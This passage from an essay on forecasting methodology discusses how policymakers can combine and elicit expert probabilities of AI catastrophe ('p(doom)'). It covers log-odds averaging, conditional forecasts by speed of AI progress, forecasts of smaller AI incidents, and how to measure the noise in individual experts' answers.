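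For the two camps in the adversarial collaboration, the result depends on how he combines their probabilities. The concerned group's 20% supports the rule, and the sceptical group's 0.12% counts against it. Their mean of 10% supports it, but averaging their log-odds gives 1.7%, which doesn't. Here he would do better to find out why the camps disagree, or to look for a cheaper rule, than to refine the weights.

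An official considering a rule also needs to know how much it would reduce the risk, which p(doom) doesn't measure. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay used an asteroid to illustrate the problem. If people were sure to deflect any asteroid that threatened the Earth, the probability of a catastrophic impact would be almost zero, but they would still need to deflect it. Similarly, an expert may give a low p(doom) because she expects governments to act, so her low figure isn't a reason for them not to act.

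Conditional questions avoid some of this confusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress. With slow progress, the median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe was 0.08% by 2030 and 1% by 2050. With rapid progress, it was 1% by 2030 and 5% by 2050. An official can combine these forecasts with his own view of how fast AI will progress, and update the result as news comes in. Experts could also give separate forecasts with and without the safety rule.

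Forecasts of less extreme events are also useful. The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%. The two groups broadly agree here, although they disagreed about extinction in the persuasion tournament, and people will be able to check the outcome. These forecasts give officials a reason to prepare for serious accidents regardless of whose p(doom) they trust.

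### What to record when asking

People who ask for a p(doom) can make the answer far more useful by defining the catastrophe, giving a date, and stating what to assume about AI progress and government action. Before asking, they should also find out and record whether the respondent already has a figure, what it is, and roughly when she last reconsidered it. If asked afterwards, she may mistake the answer she has just given for an opinion she already had.

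The expert should then give her reasons, including the best one she can think of for a higher figure and the best one for a lower figure. She should also say how much she has moved her answer towards other people's. If she privately thinks 2% but reports 5% because most other experts say so, the elicitor should record both numbers but include only the 2% in an average with those experts' figures.

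The elicitor should then ask for the probability in a second format, such as odds, and ask again some weeks later. Suppose the image-recognition researcher first says 5%, then "1 in 200" when asked for odds, and 3% when asked for a percentage six weeks later. Half the squared difference between two log-odds roughly estimates the noise variance. The estimate is 0.14 for the two percentages, which would make her look nearly as steady as Anna, but about 2.8 for the first percentage and the odds, three times Ben's.

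Two answers from one person are far too few to set her weight. With several hundred respondents, the elicitor could compare the noise in answers from people who already had a figure with the noise in answers from people who formed one on request, in both formats. He could then replace the invented 0.1 and 0.9 with measured values. He would still have to guess the persistent error, but if he published the anonymized individual answers, other people could try different weights for it.
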